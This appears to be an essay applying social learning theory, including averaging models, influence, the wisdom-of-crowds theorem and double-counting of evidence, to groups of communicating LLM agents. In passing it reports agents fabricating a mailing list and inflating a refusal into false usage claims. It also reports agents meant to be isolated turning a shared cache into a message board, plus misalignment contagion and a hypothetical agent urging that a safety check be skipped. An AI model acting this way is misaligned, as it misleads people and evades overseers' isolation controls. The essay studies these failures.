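# When Networked Agents Converge to Truth or to Error: Social Learning Theory and Communicating AI Agents

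## What it means for a group of agents to converge to truth or to error

Social learning theory is the study of when groups end up right, wrong or divided, given that their members form opinions partly from their own evidence and partly from one another. Statisticians, economists and control engineers developed it, mostly with people or simple machines in mind. (Psychologists use the same name for the study of learning by imitation.) Developers now use language models as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, often in groups that exchange messages. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how far the earlier results apply to these groups.

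Suppose that ten such agents handle purchasing for a hospital. They message one another and keep a shared folder of notes, which each reads when it starts work. One agent, working from an outdated notice, wrongly concludes that a supplier of surgical gloves has closed and writes this in the folder. The other nine have evidence of their own. One has an invoice from last week, and another has an unanswered e-mail to the supplier. A few days later, the group may have dropped the mistake, all ten may have stopped ordering from the supplier, or half may order while the other half do not. Suppose instead that the first agent has its facts right but has begun to rank low prices above a safety check that its instructions require, and its notes recommend skipping the check on small orders. This recommendation may also die out or spread.

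### Signals, consensus and correctness

A signal is a piece of private evidence about the true state of the world. It is usually noisy. For example, an unanswered e-mail is more likely if the supplier has closed, but open firms also leave some e-mails unanswered. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014), a survey for mathematicians, uses a simple model of this. The state is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each agent receives one signal that matches the state with probability ½ + δ, where δ is between 0 and ½. Given the state, the signals are independent, so one agent receiving a wrong signal doesn't change the chance that another does.

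With δ = 0.1, an agent that trusts its own signal is right 60 per cent of the time. Ten agents that pooled their signals and followed the majority, breaking ties at random, would be right about 73 per cent of the time, and a hundred about 98 per cent. A group can thus have the evidence for a good answer when no single member does, and social learning theory is mostly about failures in which the group has that evidence and still goes wrong. These figures depend on the signals being independent. Ten agents that all read the same outdated notice have only one signal between them, and ten copies of one language model may well misread a document in the same way.

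An agent's opinion is the answer it would give or, in finer-grained models, the probability it assigns to a claim (its credence). Consensus means that all agents hold the same opinion, whether or not it is correct. Mossel and Tamuz ask separately whether each agent's opinion settles down, whether all agents settle on the same opinion, and whether they settle on the truth.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a run in which seven agents, each of which saw the other six agents' answers, judged the false claim that spiders run toward people for protection when they sense danger. The agents disagreed at first, so at least one of them must have started out right, since the question was true-or-false. By the third round, all seven had answered "true".

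The AI Village, a project in which commercial models work on open-ended goals, each with its own computer, and talk in a group chat, offers a messier case. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, four of the models were organising a public event in 2025 when OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then searched for the missing contacts for four days, although several humans told them that the list had never existed. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, estimates that this took more than eight hours of every agent's time and blames sycophantic agreement, the tendency of models to go along with what others assert. This is one incident, and Tekofsky warns that the Village can show that a behaviour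 is possible but doesn't provide controlled measurements. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar persistence in experiments, where a belief, once established in a population of agents, was harder to dislodge than it had been to prevent.

Agents can also be correct without agreeing, though this attracts less notice. If the ten purchasing agents have credences between 0.6 and 0.95 that the supplier is open, they all lean toward the right answer but have no consensus. Agents may also differ because they are right about different things. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared storage space that the prompt described to each agent as its own. In one run, two agents each had to find the eighth term of a different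 sequence. Both saved their result under the same name, so the second value, 77, replaced the first. The first agent later read 77, noted that it was incorrect, and submitted its own answer, 52. Both agents were right, and a rule forcing them to agree would have made one of them wrong.

The agent that recommends skipping the safety check instead shows a value deviation, meaning that its expressed priorities depart from those its training or instructions gave it. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measures such deviations by asking an agent ten yes-or-no questions about each of 56 values from an established psychological survey. Another language model scores the replies from 0 to 10, and Liu and colleagues look for shifts in the score after the agent has read what other agents wrote. Some of the shifts they induced spread through the group and others faded. The scores measure what an agent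 expresses, and the paper leaves open how this relates to anything inside the model.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with ordinary settings drifted toward antisocial behaviour through interaction alone, without retraining. When agents make a factual mistake, further evidence tends to move them toward the truth. It is harder to say whether anything similarly corrects their values.

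### Who hears whom

A network, or topology, is the pattern of who receives whose messages. In a complete network, every agent receives messages from every other. In a ring, the agents form a closed circle and each receives messages from its neighbours, often only the one before it. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not communicate directly with one another. In a chain, the agents act in order and each receives messages only from the one before it.

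For ten agents, the complete network has 90 one-way links, the star 18, a one-way ring 10 and the chain 9. The number of links is only a rough guide to how an error spreads, because position also matters. At the head of a chain, the agent with the wrong idea about the glove supplier passes it down to nine others. At the tail, no other agent hears it, but in many designs the last agent delivers the group's answer, which is worse. In a star, the agent can reach everyone directly from the centre, but from any other position its claim has to get past the central agent first. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) accordingly treats the star as one extreme, centralised routing, and the complete network as the other, decentralised deliberation.

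Comparisons between network layouts often also involve differences in how the groups decide. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) compares groups of five agents in complete, star, chain and ring layouts, and in a "mesh" in which each agent hears three others. The complete and mesh groups decide by majority vote, while the star, chain and ring groups leave the decision to one designated agent. A difference in errors between a complete group and a chain may therefore come from the layout or from how the group decides.

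### How text becomes influence

A language model produces each reply from its trained parameters, which do not ordinarily change while it works, and its context, which is the text it is given for that reply. One agent influences another when its words enter the other's context. In Liu and colleagues' networks, a link from one agent to another means that the second agent's input includes the first agent's response. Instructions, evidence and hearsay all arrive as text, though labels can mark who wrote what.

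Stored notes extend this over time. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the memory cycle in the AI Village. Each session opens with a prompt that contains the agent's goal, recent chat messages and its memory file. After 40 actions the agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Conclusions survive this process better than doubts do. In one project the agents built a tool to check eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded the refusal as proof that the tool was useful and noted that all later outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more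 than 100 million people.

Commercial platforms now let several agents work from the same notes. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and a memory store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent can read and edit the documents unless the developer chooses read-only access, and changes stay in sync across the sessions that share the store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes sharing stores across agents, with different access for each. A store that every agent can read and write behaves much like a complete network with a delay. An agent may read a note a month after another agent wrote it, when the author is no longer available to answer questions about it.

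Such links can form without a designer intending them. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, two of the four agents each held half of a calculation that neither could finish alone, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. With a shared store, both agents in the pair reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 runs of a second version that another researcher built independently. With private stores, this never happened. The nine models in the study differed greatly in whether they wrote down their intermediate results, but agents nearly always read an entry once it was visible. Abrahamsson and colleagues point to July 2026, when agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated from one another turned a shared software cache into a message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on it.

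An agent can read a note without being influenced by it, as the agent that rejected 77 shows. The kind of content also matters. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) found that a preference for long answers passed from biased records to later agents that used the same store, but a bias toward authority did not pass in any of 15 controlled runs.

### Three families of model

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines social learning as updating one's beliefs by observing others' actions, observing the results of those actions, or talking with others. The main families of formal models follow these routes fairly closely and differ in how agents use the information they receive.

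In averaging models, each agent shares a numerical opinion with its neighbours and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its own opinion and theirs. The statistician Morris DeGroot pioneered the approach in 1974 by applying standard results about random processes to social life. An averaging agent does not consider why its neighbours hold their opinions. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the glove supplier being open, and a colleague whose opinion it weights equally with its own assigns 0.1, it moves to 0.5, even though it has last week's invoice from the supplier on file.

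In Bayesian models, an agent sees what others chose and uses the rules of probability to infer what they must have known. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published the founding papers in 1992. Their agents act one after another, and each has a private signal and sees the earlier choices. A purchasing agent that saw two colleagues drop the supplier would infer that they probably had evidence and weigh this against its own invoice. Even when each agent reasons soundly, a long line of them can end up disregarding their own signals, which economists call an information cascade.

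In the remaining family, agents learn by trial and share their results. *Learning from Neighbours*, by Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, gave it an influential form in 1998. Each agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs, sees what its own and its neighbours' choices yielded, and adjusts. The hospital's agents would place small orders with the supplier and report whether any gloves came. The group produces its evidence by acting, so if everyone abandons an option early, nobody learns any more about it. Agents learned in a similar way in a gaming contest in the AI Village. Some announced which games they were beating, others copied them, and Tekofsky reports that the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers reran the contest without shared information, the agents stuck with whatever game they had landed on first.

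Researchers have long disagreed about which family to use. Those who favour simple rules argue that such rules assume the least about people. Bayesians reply that anyone free to pick the rule can pick one that produces the result they want, so it is better to assume only rationality, even if rational behaviour then turns out to be extremely complicated. Mossel and Tamuz, who report both arguments, think that models of this sort can serve at most as allegories of real life.

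With language models there is less need to assume a rule for how agents respond to messages, because an experimenter can show the same agent thousands of messages and measure its responses. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, did this with eight fairly small models, measuring their credences by the probabilities they assigned to the digits of a numerical answer. In populations simulated from these measurements, each model's own bias and the wording of the messages drove the outcome, and the wiring of the network explained almost none of it. For four of the eight models, the population came to assign high credence to false claims. By contrast, Mossel and Tamuz had found that network structure matters in the classical models, which make very different assumptions about the agents and in which decentralised networks tend to promote learning.

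These findings concern different agents and do not strictly contradict each other, but anyone connecting ten language models needs to know which applies. The question is which features of the agents, the network and the evidence determine whether the group ends up right, wrong or divided. The answer may differ between the agent with a false belief about a supplier and the one that has stopped caring about the safety check.

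## Repeated averaging and the condition that no agent keeps too much influence

Averaging agents are the simplest case, and for them it is possible to work out exactly which networks lead a group to the truth. Suppose that each agent's opinion is an estimate of how many days the hospital's stock of gloves will last. DeGroot's rule for each round of averaging is

x(t+1) = T x(t)

where x(t) lists the agents' opinions after t rounds, and T is a matrix, or table of weights, with a row and a column for each agent. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each row sums to 1. The weights stay the same from round to round, so the opinions after t rounds are Tᵗ x(0), the starting opinions multiplied t times by the same matrix.

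*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) explains that the first round of averaging can be fully rational. If the signals are independent and normally distributed, a Bayesian would also take a weighted average, with more weight on the more precise signals. The agents are naive because they keep the same weights in later rounds, when the opinions they hear already incorporate one another.

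### When averaging agents agree

Averaging agents reach consensus if their network is strongly connected and aperiodic. In a strongly connected network, an opinion can travel from any agent to any other, directly or through intermediaries. In an aperiodic network, the lengths of the closed loops have no common divisor greater than 1. Without aperiodicity, opinions can oscillate forever, as when two agents each adopt the other's latest opinion. In a strongly connected network, one agent that gives some weight to its own previous opinion is enough to prevent this. Agreement follows because an average can't lie outside the range of its inputs. At least one of the agents with the highest opinion hears a lower one, at least one of those with the lowest hears a higher one, and the range shrinks towards zero.

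An agent that listens only to itself breaks the first condition. Mossel and Tamuz call an agent with a fixed opinion a cheater and leave its effect as an exercise. The answer follows from Golub and Jackson's general convergence theorem. If one agent is a cheater and its opinion can reach everyone, all the others end up holding that opinion, however many they are and whatever evidence they started with. If two cheaters hold different opinions, the others settle on various mixtures of the two and the group stays divided.

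### Influence as a share of the final opinion

The value on which the agents agree is a weighted average of their starting opinions, s₁x₁(0) + … + sₙxₙ(0), and sᵢ is the influence of agent i. To find these weights, let one round pass and treat the new opinions, T x(0), as if they were the starting ones. The group is still heading for the same consensus, so the weights s must give the same total for T x(0) as for x(0). This can hold for every possible x(0) only if s = sT. In the language of linear algebra, s is a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1, a row of numbers that multiplication by T leaves unchanged. For a single agent the equation reads

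sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢTᵢⱼ

An agent's influence is therefore the sum of its listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives the agent. Google's PageRank uses much the same principle to rank web pages.

If all links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to every opinion it hears, including its own, then solving the equation gives agent i an influence of dᵢ divided by the sum of dⱼ over all agents j, where dᵢ is the number of opinions agent i averages.

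If 100 such agents form a ring, each averages its own opinion with those of its two neighbours, so dᵢ is 3 for everyone and each agent has influence 3/300, or 0.01. In a star, the hub averages all 100 opinions, and each of the 99 other agents, the leaves, averages its own opinion with the hub's. The hub's influence is 100/298, about 0.336, and each leaf's is 2/298, about 0.0067. If the hub's estimate of the glove stock starts out 30 days too high, the whole group ends up about 10 days too high. The same mistake by a leaf moves the group by about five hours, and by an agent on the ring, about seven. A star therefore protects the group slightly better than a ring does against a leaf's error, but much worse against the hub's.

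Suppose that all signals are independent and equally noisy, each with variance v. The consensus then has variance v Σ sᵢ², the same as the plain average of 1/Σ sᵢ² signals. This effective number of signals shows how much evidence is lost. It is 100 for the ring but only 298² / (100² + 99 × 2²), about 8.5, for the star. It stays below 9 however large the star grows, because the hub's influence never falls below one third.

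| Layout of 100 agents | Largest influence | Effective number of signals | Shift in the consensus when one agent starts off by d | Rounds needed to halve the most persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01d | full agreement after one round |
| Ring | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01d | about 527 |
| Star | 0.336 | 8.5 | 0.336d from the hub, 0.0067d from a leaf | 1 |

The effective number can overstate how well the star does when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose each signal is right with probability 0.6, as in the earlier example of the supplier that may have closed, and the group chooses whichever answer is nearer the consensus. A ring of 100 agents is then right about 98 per cent of the time, the same as the majority vote in that example. The star is right about 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, because the hub's signal outweighs the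 leaves unless at least 75 of the 99 contradict it. Adding leaves doesn't help, because in a large star they reliably outvote a mistaken hub only if each signal is right more than three quarters of the time. Mossel and Tamuz prove more generally that, for signals of a given quality, equal influence gives the group its best chance of being right.

These figures assume that leaves weight the hub no more than themselves, and giving the hub more weight makes things worse. *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies agents who weight their neighbours by how many neighbours those have, and shows that in large networks a strong preference for well-connected agents can destroy the group's accuracy. In the star above, weights proportional to the number of opinions each agent averages would raise the hub's influence from 0.336 to about 0.6.

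### How fast they agree

The speed of agreement depends on the other eigenvalues of T. Any starting disagreement is a sum of patterns, and in each round T multiplies each pattern by its own eigenvalue. The pattern that lasts longest has the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, λ₂, so the time to approximate consensus is roughly proportional to −1/log|λ₂|. In the star, λ₂ is 0.5, so disagreement halves each round. In the ring, it is about 0.9987, because information from one side takes many rounds to reach the other. In general, agreement is slow when a sizeable part of the group listens mostly to its own members, or when only a few links connect one part to the rest.

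Speed and accuracy have no fixed relation under this rule. The complete network is fast and accurate, the star is fast but inaccurate, and the ring is slow but accurate. Golub and Jackson give an example of a slow and inaccurate group, in which agents trust themselves almost entirely and give their little remaining weight to one particular agent. Many other studies find that fast agreement does harm, but they mostly concern agents that must keep producing evidence, whereas here all the evidence exists at the start. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that the density of a large network has no effect on what averaging agents learn, but can matter a great deal when naive agents decide one after another.

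Teams of language models often exchange only a few rounds of messages, however, so they may never reach the long-run outcome. After three rounds, an agent on the ring has heard from only three agents on either side. Its opinion is then about as accurate as an average of 5.2 independent signals, compared with 6.2 for a leaf in the star. The ring keeps its advantage only if someone averages all 100 opinions at the end. Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019), in *Finite-Time Influence Systems and the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, show more generally that a network can preserve the accuracy of the group's average in the limit yet lose it after a fixed number of rounds, or the reverse. In the star, the hub's share of the average opinion is 0.495 after one round and 0.257 after two, before settling near 0.336.

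### The wise-crowds theorem

Golub and Jackson ask what happens as a group grows. Their agents start with independent signals between 0 and 1, each equal on average to the true value μ. Every signal has a variance of at least some σ² > 0, so the group cannot succeed merely because one member already knows the answer. They call a sequence of ever larger networks wise if all agents' final opinions converge to μ in probability, meaning that the chance of any agent's final opinion missing μ by more than a given amount goes to zero. They prove that the sequence is wise if and only if the largest influence in the network tends to zero.

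Let s₁ be the largest influence and v an upper bound on the variance of the signals, which exists because the signals are bounded. The consensus has mean μ and variance at most v Σ sᵢ². Since no influence exceeds s₁ and the influences sum to 1, Σ sᵢ² is at most s₁. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the chance of an error larger than ε by v s₁/ε², which tends to zero if s₁ does. (The printed proof uses σ², the lower bound on the variance, where it should use v, but the argument still holds.) Conversely, if s₁ does not tend to zero, the variance of the consensus doesn't either, because the most influential agent's noise alone adds at least σ²s₁² to it. Since the consensus is bounded, it cannot converge to a fixed value unless its variance tends to zero.

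In a suitable network, agents that never work out who knew what still approach the accuracy of an observer who collected every signal as the number of agents grows. Because the theorem covers only this limit, a developer with ten agents would do better to compute the influences directly. In a star of ten agents, for example, the consensus is about as accurate as the average of 5.8 signals.

### Prominent groups, balance and dispersion

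Influence depends on the whole matrix, but when weights are equal and links are two-way, a bad network can be recognised from its shape. The sequence is then wise if and only if the largest number of links that any agent has becomes negligible relative to the total. Moderate inequality is harmless. Bullo and colleagues consider networks that grow by preferential attachment, in which newcomers prefer to link to agents that already have many links. These networks stay wise if the chance of a link is proportional to the number of links an agent already has, but not if it rises faster than proportionally.

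In other networks, one obstacle to wisdom is a prominent group. A group is prominent if, after a certain number of rounds, everyone outside it gives it at least some minimum weight π, directly or through intermediaries. Its influence is then at least π times the combined influence of everyone else, so its share of the total is at least π/(1+π). In the star, each leaf gives the hub a weight of one half, so the hub's share is at least one third, which is almost exactly its true influence. If three supervising agents together receive a tenth of every other agent's attention, they jointly keep at least 9 per cent of the influence in a network of any size, and at least one of them keeps 3 per cent or more. Golub and Jackson prove that a prominent group always prevents wisdom if its size stays bounded as the network grows and its π doesn't shrink.

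Jackson and Golub's three-page summary of the paper, under the same title, goes further, claiming that such a group exists whenever wisdom fails. This is nearly right. If one agent keeps a fixed influence in every network of the sequence, then after enough rounds that agent makes up about that share of everyone's opinion, so it is a prominent group by itself. But the number of rounds may be huge, so inspecting who listens to whom may not reveal that agent.

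Two examples show that an agent's large influence can be hard to spot. In the first, every follower gives a leader only 1 per cent of its weight and keeps the rest for itself, while the leader gives all its followers together 1 per cent. The leader still has half of all the influence, because its share depends on the ratio of the weight it receives from each follower to the weight it gives them in total. In the second, the agents stand in a line, and each gives 90 per cent of its weight to the agent in front and 10 per cent to the one behind, with the first agent giving 90 per cent to itself. No agent has more than two listeners, counting itself, yet in a long line the first agent has about 89 per cent of the influence.

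Golub and Jackson's two sufficient conditions rule out these cases. The first, balance, requires a fixed limit on how many times more weight a small group receives from outside than it gives to the outside. The size that counts as small can grow arbitrarily slowly with the network, but it must grow without bound. The star fails balance because the leaves give the hub n/2 times the weight it gives them, or 50 times when n is 100. The line satisfies balance because this ratio never exceeds a fixed number, but it fails the second condition, minimal out-dispersion. That condition requires every finite group above some fixed size to give at least a fixed amount of weight to any set of agents that makes up almost the whole network. The line fails because its first agents give no weight beyond their immediate neighbours, however many other agents there are.

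Balance and out-dispersion together guarantee wisdom, but neither is enough alone. The proof uses the fact that agents get their influence from those who listen to them. If a few agents held most of the influence, balance would limit how much they could draw from the many agents with almost none, and out-dispersion would force them to give away part of their own, so they could not keep it. Golub and Jackson concede that the conditions can be hard to check for a given sequence of networks.

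### Agents that stay anchored to their first opinion

DeGroot's agents eventually dissolve their own evidence in the common opinion. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a variant in which agents hold on to some of it:

x(t+1) = aT x(t) + (1 − a) x(0)

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how open agents are to others' opinions, and in the full version each agent has its own. When a = 1 this is DeGroot's rule, and when a = 0 every agent keeps its initial opinion. For values in between, opinions converge to (1 − a)(I − aT)⁻¹ x(0), where I is the identity matrix, and agents usually still disagree.

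In the star with a = ½, a hub that starts d away from the others ends up 0.60d from their starting point, and the leaves end up 0.20d from it. Without anchoring, everyone would end up 0.336d away. The average of the final opinions is worth about 21 signals with anchoring and 8.5 without it. Anchoring thus limits the damage that a central agent can do, but the group no longer agrees, and someone has to collect and average the opinions to get the benefit. The rule may also be more sensible than it looks, since according to *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), agents that learn about a changing truth behave, in equilibrium, much as DeGroot's and Friedkin and Johnsen's rules prescribe.

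### What happens when the premises fail

The theorem assumes independent signals, but agents that share a source or a training history are unlikely to have them. If any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of signals is 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ sᵢ²), which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the effective number is about 4.8 for the ring of 100 agents and 3.4 for the star. Most of the ring's advantage is gone, and adding a hundred thousand agents would increase the effective number by almost nothing. For a team of ten copies of one model, replacing a few copies with a different model could help more than changing which agents communicate.

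Bias does more harm, because averaging cannot remove it. If agents with half the total influence overestimate the glove stock by six days on average, the consensus is three days too high in a group of any size. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, studies groups in which some agents have biased signals and the weights can change. The agents discuss one topic after another, learn the truth after each, and give more weight to anyone whose opinion was close to it. Large groups still learn the truth if all signals are unbiased. If some are biased, the consensus generally remains a mixture of biased and unbiased opinions, and it can lie arbitrarily far from the truth when there are enough biased agents. One reason is that an agent with a small, steady bias may land near the truth more often than an unbiased but erratic one, and so earn more trust, although a large group would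 do better to average the erratic agents and ignore the biased one. This matters for language models because each model's own bias had a large effect in Dhayalkar's simulations.

Golub and Jackson's theorem is strict partly because it assumes that each agent receives only one signal. According to Bullo and colleagues, Ali Jadbabaie and co-authors showed in 2012 that a continuing supply of new evidence can overcome any individual agent's influence, as long as the network has some basic connections. The hospital's agents would correct a mistaken hub if they kept receiving invoices and kept giving them weight.

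In practice, most agents may have no signal. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) extends DeGroot's rule to this case. Agents with no opinion stay silent, adopt the first opinion that reaches them, and average from then on. An agent's influence then depends less on its number of links than on how many others hear about the matter from it first. Suppose ten agents stand in a line with links in both directions, and only the first and fourth have signals. The third agent and the fifth through tenth adopt the fourth agent's opinion, while only the second adopts the first agent's. The fourth agent's signal therefore has a weight of 23/28, about 0.82, in the consensus, which is as accurate as an average of about 1.4 equally weighted signals.

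Under this rule, networks that would be wise if everyone had a signal can lose almost all of the initial information. Banerjee and colleagues construct a class of networks in which no agent has many links, yet for most placements of a few initial signals, the consensus reflects practically only one of them, an outcome they call a belief dictatorship. They also show that networks with the sparse, clustered structure of many real ones usually avoid this. To see which case is closer to reality, they simulate the process on maps of the social ties in 75 Indian villages. The consensus lost 22.4 per cent of the initial information on average when the signals started in random places, and 34.4 per cent when they started close together. The simulations show what the rule would do on these networks, but not how villagers learn.

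### Do people average?

When people estimate quantities, hearing one another's estimates has both hurt and helped. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that hearing others' estimates made participants' answers more alike but not more accurate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola later had participants revise their estimates twice after seeing their neighbours' estimates. They compared decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, with centralised ones, where one participant was connected to all the others. The collective estimate reliably improved in the decentralised groups. It was more likely to get worse in the centralised groups, because the result depended heavily on whether the central participant happened to be right.

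The theory's main result is that averaging preserves what the group knows, so an improvement needs an explanation. Becker and colleagues attribute it to participants with better first estimates revising them less. This helps because, under DeGroot's rule, agents that give their own estimates more weight have more influence. If an agent keeps a share w of the weight for itself and splits the rest as before, its influence is proportional to 1/(1 − w), so an agent that keeps 80 per cent has twice the influence of a similarly placed one that keeps 60 per cent. The consensus is more accurate than the simple average of the first estimates when the stubborn agents are the accurate ones, but not when they are merely stubborn.

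While these experiments concern how accurate groups become, *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2022) looks more closely at the rule that people follow. It reports one experiment with 665 villagers in India in 2011 and another with 350 students at a university in Mexico City in 2017. Participants in networks of seven each received a private signal about which of two states was true and made a guess. In each later round, they saw their neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again. Because participants could share only their guesses, not their confidence, the naive rule here is to follow the majority of one's neighbours. The researchers chose networks in which this rule and Bayesian reasoning lead to different guesses.

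Naive and Bayesian learners differ most clearly in a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If naive members of a clan ever all agree, each sees a majority for the shared answer in every later round, and nobody changes even if the answer is wrong. When Bayesians surrounded by other Bayesians would have abandoned a wrong answer, the villagers kept it 94.6 per cent of the time and the students 30.3 per cent. Bayesians should also ignore a neighbour who sees nothing they don't see themselves, but the villagers responded to such neighbours 93.1 per cent of the time and the students 61.4 per cent.

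Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the share of participants who reason as Bayesians, allowing them to be unsure who else does. The estimates were 10 per cent for the villagers and 50 per cent for the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The villagers' share may well be zero, and the gap between the two samples is uncertain. Neither population fits a pure Bayesian model. Their results are also less reassuring for naive learners than Golub and Jackson's theorem. In networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of links, agents who exchange exact numbers learn the truth as the group grows, but whole clans can get stuck on the wrong answer if agents exchange only yes-or-no guesses. Language models that share only their votes also leave out the information that exact numbers would carry.

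Where people can pass on numbers, their behaviour comes closer to DeGroot's original rule. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe an experiment by Luca Corazzini and co-authors in which groups of four tried to estimate the average of their initial signals. They settled on estimates that differed from the plain average in a way consistent with participants counting some signals more than once.

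## Counting the same information twice, in conversation and in shared memory

Corazzini's participants seem to have made a mistake that DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call persuasion bias in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. People who make it fail to account for possible repetition in what they hear, so they treat several reports of one piece of evidence as separate evidence. This can happen without anyone lying or repeating anything on purpose, because people pass the same evidence back and forth in ordinary conversation.

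### Why averaging works once

Suppose three purchasing agents, A, B and C, have independent and equally noisy estimates a, b and c of how many days the glove stock will last. B exchanges messages with A and C, but A and C don't communicate with each other. In the first round, each agent averages the estimates it knows. A gets (a + b)/2, B gets (a + b + c)/3 and C gets (b + c)/2, and each average is the best estimate the agent can make from what it knows.

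In the second round, B hears two opinions that contain nothing new, so it should ignore them. A and C should both adopt B's opinion outright, since B knows everything each of them knows plus the one signal each is missing. All three would then hold the plain average of the signals and could stop. According to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, DeMarzo and colleagues show that rational agents in general finish learning after finitely many rounds.

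If the agents average again instead, B moves to (5a + 8b + 5c)/18, because the opinions of A and C already include B's estimate. A moves to (5a + 5b + 2c)/12, which gives c half the weight it should have. With more rounds, the influences of A, B and C settle at 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so B's estimate ends up with 50 per cent more influence than either of the others, though it was no better.

Knowing who is accurate doesn't solve the problem. If agents weight each estimate by its precision (1 divided by its variance) and keep these weights in every round, the influence equation from the last section shows that an agent's influence is proportional to its own precision multiplied by the total precision of all the estimates it averages. It should be proportional to its own precision alone. If A's estimate is twice as precise as B's or C's, the influences of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, when they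 should be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. B counts for twice as much as C even though they are equally accurate. As DeMarzo and colleagues put it, influence depends not only on accuracy but also on how well connected an agent is.

### Why disagreements line up

DeMarzo and colleagues draw a second conclusion that is less obvious. If a group discusses many issues, its remaining disagreements converge to a single "left-right" spectrum. This follows from the eigenvalues that determine the speed of agreement. The agents use the same table of weights T for every issue, so the same pattern of disagreement outlasts the others each time. After many rounds, agent i's distance from the eventual consensus on issue k is approximately

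cₖ λ₂ᵗ vᵢ

where vᵢ is the agent's place in the slowest pattern, and cₖ measures how much of that pattern the starting opinions on issue k contained. Since vᵢ doesn't depend on the issue, it locates the agent relative to the others on all of them.

Suppose the hospital has two sites with five agents each, and every agent spreads 95 per cent of its weight evenly over its own site and 5 per cent over the other. After one round, the agents at each site agree with one another. The gap between the two sites shrinks by a tenth per round, so 35 per cent of the original gap remains after ten rounds. An observer who arrived then would find the agents split by site on the glove supplier, the couriers and the storage rules, although these issues are unrelated and agents at the same site may have disagreed at first. Disagreements are sure to line up in this way only if one pattern of disagreement fades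 more slowly than all the others. In the ring and the star, several patterns tie for slowest, so disagreements on different issues need not line up.

### From repetition to false certainty

When an agent averages estimates, its weights sum to 1, so repetition changes how much each source's evidence counts without making anyone more confident. If an agent instead adds up evidence for or against a claim, repetition can also make it far too confident. Suppose that an unanswered e-mail is twice as likely if the glove supplier has closed as if it is still open. If the agent starts with a probability of closure of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, Bayes' rule doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.667. An agent that finds the e-mail mentioned in five notes and treats each mention as new evidence doubles the odds five times, to 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97.

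The error can also outweigh better evidence. Suppose the agent also has an invoice that is ten times as likely if the supplier is open as if it has closed. The correct probability of closure is then 0.17, but the agent gets 0.76 if it counts the e-mail five times.

In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Krishna Dasaratha and Kevin He work out what this mistake does to agents that act one after another. Each agent receives a signal and sees the probabilities that earlier agents assigned to a claim. It wrongly assumes that each of them relied only on a private signal. Their rule is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up:

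ℓᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ ℓⱼ

Here ℓᵢ is the log-odds that agent i settles on, zᵢ is the log-odds implied by its own signal, and Mᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to an earlier agent j. If everyone sees all predecessors and gives each a weight of 1, the second agent settles on z₂ + z₁, the third on z₃ + z₂ + 2z₁, and the fourth on z₄ + z₃ + 2z₂ + 4z₁. The tenth agent counts the first signal 256 times and its own signal once. In general, an agent counts a signal once for every path through the network from the signal's source to that agent.

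Scaling these counts to sum to 1 and applying the same formula as before gives the effective number of signals, which settles at 3 in a long line, however many agents have acted. Dasaratha and He assume normally distributed signals. If one such signal points the right way 60 per cent of the time, three together do so about 67 per cent of the time. Yet the tenth agent is as confident as 512 independent signals of the average strength it saw would justify, so late agents are almost certain but wrong about a third of the time.

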